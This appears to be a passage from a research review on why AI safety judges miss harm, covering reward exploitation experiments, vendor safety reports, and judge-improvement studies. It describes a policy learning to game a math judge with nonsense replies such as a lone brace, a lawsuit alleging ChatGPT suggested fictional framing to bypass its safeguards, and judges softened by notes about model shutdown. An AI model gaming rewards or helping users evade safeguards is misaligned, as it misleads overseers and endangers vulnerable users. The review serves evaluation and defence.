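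A judge can make many kinds of error, and a policy won't necessarily exploit them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which error a policy would exploit first. They used mathematics problems, where a judge compares the policy's answer with the correct one. Some of these judges accept nonsense. They may mark a reply as correct when it contains only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:", and a policy can learn to write such replies instead of solving the problem.

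For training to reinforce such a pattern, the policy has to produce it and the judge has to accept it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards per step that replies showing the pattern would receive at the start of training. $N$ is the number of replies per training step (256 in these experiments), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the policy's replies that show the pattern before training, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts the pattern.

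In one run, for example, 2.1% of the policy's replies claimed that an advanced method had proved the answer correct, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted fake explanations of why the answer was right 90% of the time, but they appeared in only 0.6% of replies, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the claim about an advanced method first, although testing only the judge would have made the fake explanation look like the bigger risk.

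The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote such patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 replies contained any of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues were looking for. They therefore fine-tuned the policy on solutions in which they had replaced some of the answers with the patterns, at different rates for different patterns. Then they trained it against seven judges in 36 main runs, three of which were controls without added patterns.

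The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted that pattern in six of those runs, and the policy's rate of producing each pattern would have done so in only two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the two simpler measures, and exposure predicted correctly in all six. When they repeated four runs with one pattern blocked, exposure predicted correctly in three.

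Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. In some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted even more often took over later. Once nearly all of the policy's replies follow the first pattern, that pattern gets no more reward than the average reply, so a rarer pattern with a higher acceptance rate can start to replace it.

A judge's size and overall accuracy predicted its weaknesses poorly. A 35-billion-parameter judge accepted the lone brace on 85% of problems, while a specialized judge with half a billion parameters accepted any given pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. In another comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it came from (93.3%) was exploited in one.

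### Hard prompts and hidden harm

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times out of eight, the policy exploited nothing, even when a pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4. The reason lies in how GRPO compares replies. If the judge gives every accepted reply a reward of 1 and every other reply 0, and it accepts a share $q$ of the eight, an accepted reply has the advantage

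$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted reply has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only one accepted out of eight, but only about 0.5 when six are accepted. On a hard problem, most honest attempts fail, so a reply that uses a pattern that fools the judge may be the only one rewarded, and the policy then moves sharply toward that pattern. On an easy problem, honest answers earn the same reward, so using the pattern brings little benefit.

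These judges checked mathematics, so applying this to hidden harm is an inference. The closest equivalent of exposure would be how often the policy writes a given kind of harmful reply, multiplied by how often the judge passes it. If the policy often gives bad medical advice but never writes coded threats, a judge that occasionally misses the advice and usually misses the threats could cause more trouble through the advice.

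There are reasons to expect both more and less exploitation than in mathematics. One reason to expect more is that missed harm is much more common at the start. Qwen3Guard found it in 1.48% of the Llama policy's replies to harmful prompts in the first 50 steps of the main run, while the mathematics policy naturally produced the 14 patterns in about 0.01% of its replies. No one had to add the harmful replies by fine-tuning.

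On the other hand, a policy can nearly always earn a reward on a harmful prompt by refusing, which makes such prompts more like easy problems. If the judge passes seven of eight replies, each passing reply has an advantage of only 0.35, and a refusal gains as much as a harmful reply that the judge missed. But if the reward also favors detailed answers, as in the Qwen Team's second experiment, a refusal scores lower, and a safe answer that also scores well for helpfulness may be hard to write. For the request about choirs, the reply with the halls and rehearsal times could easily score highest of the eight.

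Exposure would also be harder to measure for hidden harm than for mathematics. Lyu and colleagues had a list of 14 patterns that a program could recognize, and could check every answer against the correct one. A developer looking for hidden harm would first have to decide which kinds to count, then have people label enough of the policy's replies to find the rare ones. The low agreement in the Jev audit suggests that even this labeling wouldn't always produce a clear number.

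## Reports from deployed systems

Lee, Moon and colleagues could inspect every reward that Jev gave during training. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT or Claude, so they depend mostly on what the developers publish about bad replies and the tests meant to prevent them.

A harmful reply from one of these products can involve up to three failures. Suppose an assistant tells the man looking for his former partner where and when the choirs rehearse. The assistant failed by writing the reply. Developers may also run live classifiers, which check messages during use and can block them. If one let the reply through, it failed too. A training label failed only if, before release, a judge had preferred replies like this one and the assistant learned from that preference. Anyone who reads the conversation can spot the assistant's failure, and the developer may be able to find the classifier's in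 its logs. Finding a bad training label would require searching the training data.

### Long conversations and underrated severity

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. In it, OpenAI acknowledged failures of both the assistant and a live classifier. It wrote that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

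Unlike in the choir conversation, where no single message contains the harmful request, the user here states the danger openly. The assistant recognizes it at first but fails later, so an inability to understand the original message can't explain the failure.

OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that violate its rules, but some got through, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". This failure is closer to a judge's miss than the weakening of safeguards in long conversations is. OpenAI responded by adjusting the thresholds for blocking. Like changing a judge's cutoff, this can't correct a classifier that ranks replies in the wrong order. OpenAI didn't say how often either failure happens or how long a conversation has to be before safeguards weaken.

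The press article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* describes a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The suit alleges that he used fictional framing to get past ChatGPT's safeguards by claiming to be writing a story, and that ChatGPT had suggested this.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The plan depends on recognizing which conversations are sensitive, so it may not help people who describe their distress indirectly.

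### The October 2025 results

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. Later that month, OpenAI published test results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and an *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards.

The table combines three kinds of evidence. AI graders scored replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared replies from the new model and the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how much undesired behavior had fallen in real use since August.

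| Subject | Acceptable replies, August model | Acceptable replies, October model | Fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o, clinicians | Fall in real use since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% | about 80% |

The clinicians' smaller figures don't show that the AI graders were too generous, because the two groups compared the new model with different older ones. But the graders' figures probably overstate the improvement users would notice, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. A new model that made as many mistakes overall, but in different conversations, would still score better on such a test.

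The graders might also miss the same harms as the training, because OpenAI used detailed written guides both to teach the model which replies were desirable and to track its performance. If a guide omits a form of harm, a model can score well without learning anything about it. The gains were much smaller on most of the older tests in the addendum. The share of acceptable replies rose from 80.5% to 89.0% for self-harm instructions and from 65.3% to 70.6% for threatening harassment, but fell from 93.3% to 92.5% for extremism.

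Estimates from real use don't rely on a selected set of difficult conversations, but they do depend on detecting the relevant ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, and described detection as an area of ongoing research. If its detection system misses someone hinting at suicide, that conversation may be left out of the measurements both before and after the update.

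At such low rates, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. If 500 of a million messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 450 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 22 for every real case it found. OpenAI acknowledges this tradeoff and accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

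OpenAI reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a set of long conversations chosen for their high likelihood of failure, but it didn't define reliability. If the figure were exactly 95% per reply and errors were independent, 64% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one failure, compared with 5% if the figure were 95% per conversation. The published comparison of models in long conversations used requests for self-harm instructions, so it tests whether a model keeps refusing, not whether it detects a hidden purpose.

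### How often clinicians agreed

The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. OpenAI called this fair reliability and acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree about the best response.

The strength of that agreement depends on how many of the replies were desirable. If half were, clinicians would agree 50% of the time by chance, and their Cohen's kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If 80% were, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. That second range includes the kappa of 0.21 for annotators in the Jev audit, so such cases may be hard to label even with professional training.

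The disagreement between clinicians limits how well anyone can measure a judge in this area. A judge that matched one clinician's verdicts 75% of the time would do about as well as a second clinician.

### Context from earlier conversations

A user can also spread warning signs over separate chats. The man might describe the separation one week and ask about choirs in a new chat the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's "safety summaries", which address this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and currently uses them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

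OpenAI tested these updates on conversations that imitated high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

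The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Those scores cover only summaries the model wrote, so they don't measure how often it missed a hint and therefore didn't write one. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries, so the added context apparently did little harm to normal use.

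The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison of Astra with and without safety information from other conversations. The test conversations were about self-harm and violence, and typically no single message revealed the user's purpose. Astra did significantly better with the added information on all the test sets. OpenAI runs its main safety evaluations without product-level safeguards, so a bad reply in them is a failure of the assistant, not of a live classifier.

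In a separate test, automated attackers adapted their messages to Astra's answers over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attempts, a standard that gets stricter as that number grows. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI had not used these attackers in Astra's training.

Later models can lose some of this resistance. In November 2026, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the conditions under which both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

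### Anthropic's multi-turn tests

Anthropic also tests its Claude models in multi-turn conversations. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. This matters because a model that first raises concerns in the fourth turn may already have given harmful help in the third.

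In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns. It produced fewer failed or borderline replies in a new test on election integrity. But its answers about harm reduction (making a risky activity less dangerous) were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Scoring only whether the model answered or refused would miss this problem.

Single-message tests don't always predict how a model will behave in longer conversations. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

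Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better in the claude.ai app, where Anthropic adds written safety instructions. The instructions don't retrain the model, so it must already have been able to give some of the better replies. A poor reply without the instructions therefore doesn't prove that the model never learned to recognize the harm.

### An outside test of mental-health conversations

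The research organization Transluce ran a broader test of assistants in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 157 artificial users and 77 versions of AI models from several developers. AI judges scored 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Human labeling was one of several checks on the judges.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. Recent models almost never encouraged or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested the story was about the user's own suicide. Transluce calls this a gray area. A judge misled by the fictional framing could easily overlook this weakness.

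Transluce tested how several companies' products treat people in a mental-health crisis. It found that consumer apps generally weren't safer than the same models accessed through developer interfaces, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. Anthropic's results for claude.ai, which appear to conflict with this finding, are about harmful requests. Transluce signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for special access, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about real use. That made the simulations more realistic, but also made the test partly dependent on the companies it evaluated.

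### Averages across languages and subjects

Developers' tests can include multiple languages without showing how well a model handles each one. OpenAI's system card for *ChatGPT agent* describes the company's Production Benchmarks as multi-turn conversations in multiple languages, scored by AI graders. The October 2025 results have one score per type of harm and no separate scores for each language. If 5% of the conversations were in Telugu, for example, and the share of acceptable replies in Telugu fell from 90% to 50%, the overall score would drop by only two percentage points.

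Failures on rare subjects can go unnoticed in the same way. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and identified 332 about mental health. Only about 15 of those (4.5%) concerned a suicidal crisis, and about three (0.9%) concerned psychosis. A model could mishandle all 18 with almost no effect on its overall score.

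OpenAI addressed part of this problem with MentalHealthBench, published in September 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes 1,215 artificial conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies and 53.5% aren't acute. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria and a third reviewed them. The specialists came from 22 countries and knew 19 languages among them, but that doesn't show how well a model performs in any of those languages. Models still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency.

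### Why a bad reply doesn't identify a bad label

OpenAI disclosed that it used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade MentalHealthBench, which is more than developers usually say about a judge. But the model's name doesn't indicate its parameter count, and the model used for grading may not be the model that supplied training labels. Developers rarely publish the size of their training judges or how much of each conversation those judges received, so none of these results is evidence for or against small judges in particular.

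A missed label is only one possible cause of the weakening OpenAI described in long conversations. Safety training may have included too few long examples, or the judge may have labeled them correctly but a reward model received only the last part of each. The model may also have learned the right behavior but given too much weight to recent messages. Any of these could produce the same harmful reply after a hundred turns.

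The cause of Opus 5's overly detailed answers is just as hard to trace. They could have come from training with a judge that missed some of the harm and preferred fuller answers, or from training with accurate harm labels and a strong reward for detail on unrelated prompts.

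## Experiments that enlarge the judge or give it more context

A developer who suspects a blind spot can change one thing about the judge and run it again, instead of tracing bad replies back to their labels. They could use a larger model, ask for reasoning before the verdict, supply a written policy or more of the conversation, give the judge specialized training, or send hard cases to a stronger one. A fair comparison needs the changes in recall and false alarms, as well as the cost, but several of the studies below report only accuracy or F1.

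### Judge size and prompt design

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) started with 37 general-purpose models, the largest open one with 70 billion parameters. Thirty of them could reliably return a verdict in a machine-readable format. The researchers tested each of the 30 with the same five prompts, so the effect of size can be separated from the effect of prompting. One person labeled the full test set of 534 English items, which were mostly single chatbot replies, some of them harmful, illegal or otherwise undesirable.

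Larger models generally did better when scores were averaged over the prompts. Among models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5 (7 billion) reached an F1 score of 0.85. But Gemma 2 (27 billion) and Mixtral (47 billion) both fell short of the study's 0.9 threshold for larger models, and the cheaper of two Gemini models beat the more expensive one.

The best prompt depended on the model. Open models with 32 billion parameters or more scored highest when the prompt led them through the judgment step by step, and GPT-4o reached 0.96 this way, the best result in the study. Most smaller models did better with a short prompt or a plain list of criteria. With the step-by-step prompt, models with up to 32 billion parameters often returned only 74% to 85% of their verdicts on the jailbreak items in a usable form.

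Biskupski and Kleber recommend models with at least 32 billion parameters, but also the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which benefited from the step-by-step prompt as the larger models did. Their results don't establish a minimum size, because the trend has exceptions on both sides. The results also don't show how much of the gain came from fewer misses, or whether any of it was on implicit harm.

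Small judges can look more reliable than they are, because a judge with a blind spot can make the same mistake every time. When Biskupski and Kleber ran the 12 best models five times on the same items, the verdicts matched at least 95.5% of the time, and some small models were more consistent than GPT-4o. The models' written explanations were more informative than their consistency. Between 80% and 86% of Qwen2.5 7B's explanations were of high quality, compared with up to 98% of GPT-4o's, and some of the poor ones didn't match the verdict they were meant to justify.

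### Reasoning, a written policy and debate

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) report recall and false alarms separately in *CourtGuard*. They tested judges on chatbot replies obtained with nine jailbreak methods. Three annotators had labeled the replies under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks.

CourtGuard judges a reply by staging a debate between copies of a language model. It first retrieves the policy passages that seem most relevant to the reply. One copy then argues that the reply is dangerous, another defends it, and both have to cite the policy. After two rounds, a third copy gives the reply two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaking the rules and one for practical danger. CourtGuard treats a total of 5 or 6 as unsafe.

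| Judge | Recall | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B, plain prompt | 68% | 23% |
| gpt-oss 20B, reasoning prompt | 79% | 21% |
| gpt-oss 20B, MLCommons policy | 89% | 10% |
| gpt-oss 20B, CourtGuard | 96% | 12% |
| Llama-3 70B, plain prompt | 21% | 30% |
| Llama-3 70B, reasoning prompt | 74% | 21% |
| Llama-3 70B, MLCommons policy | 73% | 6% |
| Llama-3 70B, CourtGuard | 88% | 6% |
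| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 90% | 7% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 94% | 15% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 16% | 13% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 4% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 42% | 34% |

The reasoning prompt raised recall without adding false alarms. But it and the plain prompt came from different earlier studies, so differences in wording may explain part of the gain, especially Llama-3's rise from 21% to 74%.

Compared with the reasoning prompt, the written policy mainly reduced false alarms. It raised recall by 11 points for gpt-oss and barely changed it for Llama-3. The annotators had used the same MLCommons policy, so the judge had the same standard used to score its verdicts. This makes the experiment a fair test of whether a policy can correct a difference in standards, but weaker evidence of whether a policy helps a judge notice harm it would otherwise not understand.

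CourtGuard added another 6 points of recall for gpt-oss and 15 for Llama-3, but not all of the gain came from the debate, because CourtGuard could also draw on OpenAI's usage policies. On a separate benchmark, its accuracy with gpt-oss was 84% with the MLCommons policy alone and 89% when OpenAI's policies were added. A two-round debate also requires five model outputs per verdict instead of one, plus retrieval. The second round did not increase recall for gpt-oss.

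WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model, came within two points of CourtGuard's best recall with a single call, but raised a few more false alarms. Greater size alone did little to help the ShieldGemma models tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The largest found far more harm than the smaller two but also flagged a third of the harmless replies, so it did only slightly better than chance. Most of the harm in this test was probably explicit in the replies, since jailbreaks aim to obtain plainly forbidden material.

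OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, built to read a developer's policy at the time of the verdict and reason about how it applies. A developer can therefore change the rules without retraining the judge. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 43.2%, but both models got more than half of the test wrong.

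The reasoning takes a lot of computing power. Maginative reports that OpenAI has used up to 16% of total computing power for this kind of safety check in some recent launches. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's technical report, adds that classifiers trained on large labeled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that checking everything may take too much time and computing power. In the earlier test with AI companions, suitable rules raised the 20-billion-parameter model's recall only modestly.

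### Training a small judge to reason

A small judge may gain more from being trained to reason than from being prompted to. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model to write a brief analysis of a passage and then decide whether the passage was safe. They used GRPO, the method from the Jev study, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the analysis contained. In the same run, the judge also learned to rate text quality.

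Its accuracy on new safety examples rose from close to chance to above 90% over 500 training steps, with most of the gain in the first 100. The safety task needed only 3,192 training examples, but the run used 64 graphics processors.

However, the examples were easier than real cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had judged each passage eight times, and Tan and colleagues kept only the passages on which all eight verdicts agreed. This removes inconsistent labels, but also many borderline cases. If the larger model consistently labels some kind of implicit harm as safe, the small judge learns to do the same. The training also combined reasoning with new labeled examples, so the results don't show how much reasoning contributed by itself.

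Tan and colleagues then used the judge to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy to continue web text. The policy's average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, with the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss as the reference judge. They compared training with the two judges only on text quality, where the large judge generally did better but the small one came close. A comparison on hidden harm would be more useful here.

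Reasoning can also make false alarms harder to control. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning raised accuracy in safety detection, but with false alarms on 15.3% of safe items. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterward. Raising the cutoff normally reduces false alarms, but it works poorly when wrong verdicts have probabilities as extreme as correct ones. Under a strict limit on false alarms, recall can therefore be lower with reasoning than without it.

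Extreme probabilities would also cause problems in training. If a judge outputs 1% or 99% for nearly every reply after reasoning, the reward is close to the yes/no reward that increased missed harm in the Jev study.

### Rules that a judge doesn't follow

If a judge misses harm because it uses the wrong standard, the obvious remedy is to write down the right one. Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges then apply it. Their 13 judges range from 3 to 235 billion parameters where sizes are known, and three have 8 billion or fewer.

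The basic definition counted a request as unsafe if it promoted or sought serious harm in one of five categories, such as self-harm or hate. One altered definition counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter one counted any mention of the five categories as unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm. Human annotators had recorded the category and severity of each request, so Alloula and colleagues knew which verdicts should change when the definition changed.

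The altered definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5%. Removing the definition changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The judges had apparently been using the standard they learned in training, and the written definition had seemed to work because it closely matched that standard.

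Alloula and colleagues tested whether the judges were simply bad at following instructions by giving them a deliberately absurd rule that any mention of a ball sport is unsafe and everything else is safe. Most judges classified more than 95% of texts about sports and other harmless subjects correctly under this rule. Two specialized guard classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, did much worse.

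Judges followed the same rule less reliably when the text was really harmful. Under the sports rule, every request in the multilingual set counts as safe, since none mentions a ball. Most judges followed the rule, but the Claude models, the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya and the Nvidia classifier still flagged more than 15% of the requests. A judge that applies a rule correctly elsewhere can therefore still fall back on its training when the rule contradicts it.

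Suleymanov and colleagues may have overlooked this distinction. As evidence that CourtGuard adapts to new policies, they had it identify vandalism among 100 Wikipedia edits. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the underlying model. Wikipedia's rules on vandalism rarely conflict with a model's safety training, so this test is more like the one about ball sports than the one about self-harm.

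Alloula and colleagues hid the purpose of the task by asking the judges to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2", with the same criteria but no mention of safety. The judges then adapted to the altered definitions more than twice as well. Accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons but fell from 68% to 49% in one of the other two, so a developer would have to check the new wording on labeled examples. The change costs almost nothing to run, but a judge that adapts more easily is also easier to mislead with a bad rule.

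In the choir example, a developer might add a rule against helping anyone find a person who has cut off contact. If the judge still picks the list of rehearsals, the rule may have been unclear, or the judge may have failed to apply it. The developer could check whether the rule has any effect by running the same items with and without it and counting how many verdicts change.

### Explanations and earlier turns

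Giving judges facts helped more than giving them rules, at least when the facts were new to them. Alloula and colleagues had people write 194 requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, around the end of many judges' training data. Each request was meant to require knowledge of the new term to tell whether it was safe. A short explanation of the term raised the average F1 score by 0.06 and brought two cheaper models level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The change ranged from a gain of 0.09 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss to a slight loss for Qwen3.

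Explaining regional terms in the multilingual set did not consistently help the judges. Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges already knew those terms. Verdicts changed about twice as often on the set with new terms, and more often for requests with rare words, which supports their view. Irrelevant notes did little damage in either set.

This is encouraging for euphemisms, because a developer could attach a definition whenever a known codeword appears. But when requests gave ordinary words new meanings, explaining those meanings changed many of the judges' verdicts on some requests and none on others.

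Judges may also lack the earlier turns of a conversation, but there is less evidence that supplying them helps. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the jailbreak tests still missed most attacks when it had the whole conversation. Alloula and colleagues also cite work in which Llama Guard and similar classifiers missed a large share of harm that depended on a description of the user, even when they had that description. Special training seems to help judges use conversation history, as it did for the small conversation detector.

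### A note about the consequences of a verdict

More text in the prompt can also make a judge worse. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judges the same 1,520 replies but varied a note about what would happen to the model under evaluation. One note said low scores would lead to retraining, another said they would lead to permanent shutdown, and a third said high safety scores would lead to release to millions of users. The judges had 32, 72 and 671 billion parameters, so none was small.

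The largest effect in the main results was on subtly harmful replies. The 32-billion-parameter judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, flagged 33.1% of them without a note and 23.3% when given a note that high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues had expected that note to make judges stricter.

The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report an average shift of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points toward leniency, but averaging their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, 46 moved toward leniency, 16 moved toward strictness, and 10 didn't change. On one benchmark, the notes often made the judges flag slightly fewer clearly safe replies too, so adding notes was partly like raising the cutoff for flagging a reply, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

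The DeepSeek-R1 judge wrote out its reasoning, but a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences, so a developer reading them would have had no hint of the cause. A judge doesn't need to know what its verdicts are for, so developers can avoid the problem by not telling it. No one has tested whether small judges react the same way.

### Escalation to a stronger judge

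*Trust or Escalate* (2024) develops a general method for sending a weaker judge's verdicts to a stronger one only when the weaker judge's confidence is low. The method measures confidence by having the judge simulate several annotators and checking how much they agree. It sets the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts match human ones at a chosen rate. This cost less than using the strongest judge throughout, and the accepted verdicts were often more reliable.

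The guarantee covers accepted verdicts as a whole, not each kind of harm. The hypothetical judge from the first section missed 27 of 40 replies with hidden harm. If it had been confident about all 1,000 replies and wrong only about those 27, it would have agreed with the human readers on 97.3% of the replies, and a developer who asked for 95% agreement would have had no reason to escalate any of them.

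A simple bound shows how much escalation can achieve. Suppose that, among harmful items, the first judge confidently flags a share $a$, confidently passes a share $m$ and is unsure about a share $u$. If the stronger judge catches a share $r$ of the unsure ones, then

$$\text{recall} = a + u\,r \;\le\; 1 - m$$

Recall can't exceed $1-m$, however good the stronger judge is. Jev confidently passed 11% of harmful replies at the lower of its two thresholds, which limits recall to 89%. The stricter threshold raises the limit to 98%, but it sends 63% of all replies to the stronger judge instead of 19%. At the prices given earlier for Jev and GPT-6 Astra, that would raise the cost per 1,000 replies from about \$2.30 to \$7.60.

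Even those limits assume a stronger judge that makes no mistakes, but in the human audit of Jev, the frontier models also passed most of the cases that Jev had confidently missed.

*SafeRoute* (2025) trains a separate router to recognize items that the small judge is likely to get wrong, even with high confidence, and send them to a larger one. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.67 (F1) with 1 billion parameters and 0.71 with 8 billion. A hypothetical perfect router did much better than either model alone while rarely using the larger one, so each model was right about some items the other got wrong. A real router has to learn from examples of the small judge's errors, which were so scarce that the developers added paraphrases. It would also need examples of hidden harm to learn to escalate it.

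Having a model check its own verdict is even cheaper, but it doesn't work well. Biskupski and Kleber had six models review their own first verdicts and explanations. F1 fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt. It fell by about 0.01 for GPT-4o and most for the two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

### Which remedy fits which cause

The three causes of a miss call for different remedies. The table rates how strong the evidence is for each remedy when small judges assess hidden harm, so a remedy that works well on explicit harm can still have a low rating.

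| Cause of the miss | Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: the judge can't work out the harmful meaning | Larger judge | Moderate for general accuracy, with exceptions; weak for hidden harm | Higher cost per label; sometimes more false alarms |
| Ability | Special training on similar cases | Fairly strong for cases like the training data, including conversations and, with balanced examples, some languages; weak elsewhere | Labeled examples, which can pass on another judge's blind spots |
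| Ability | Reasoning before the verdict | Mixed; an 8B judge improved greatly on clear-cut cases | More computation; confident false alarms |
| Ability | Escalation to a stronger judge | Good when the first judge is unsure; none for confident misses | Rises with the share of items escalated |
| Information: the judge doesn't know a term | Short explanation of the term | Moderate for new slang, from one study; no consistent gain for regional terms | Someone has to find and define the terms |
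| Information: the judge lacks the earlier turns | Conversation history | Necessary in principle; no clean test on a small judge | Longer input, which the judge may not use |
| Standard: the judge counts different things as harmful | Written policy | Good when the policy is close to what the judge learned; weak when it differs | Developers may trust a rule that has no effect |
| Standard | Neutral category names instead of "safe" and "unsafe" | Promising, from one study | Large loss of accuracy in one comparison |
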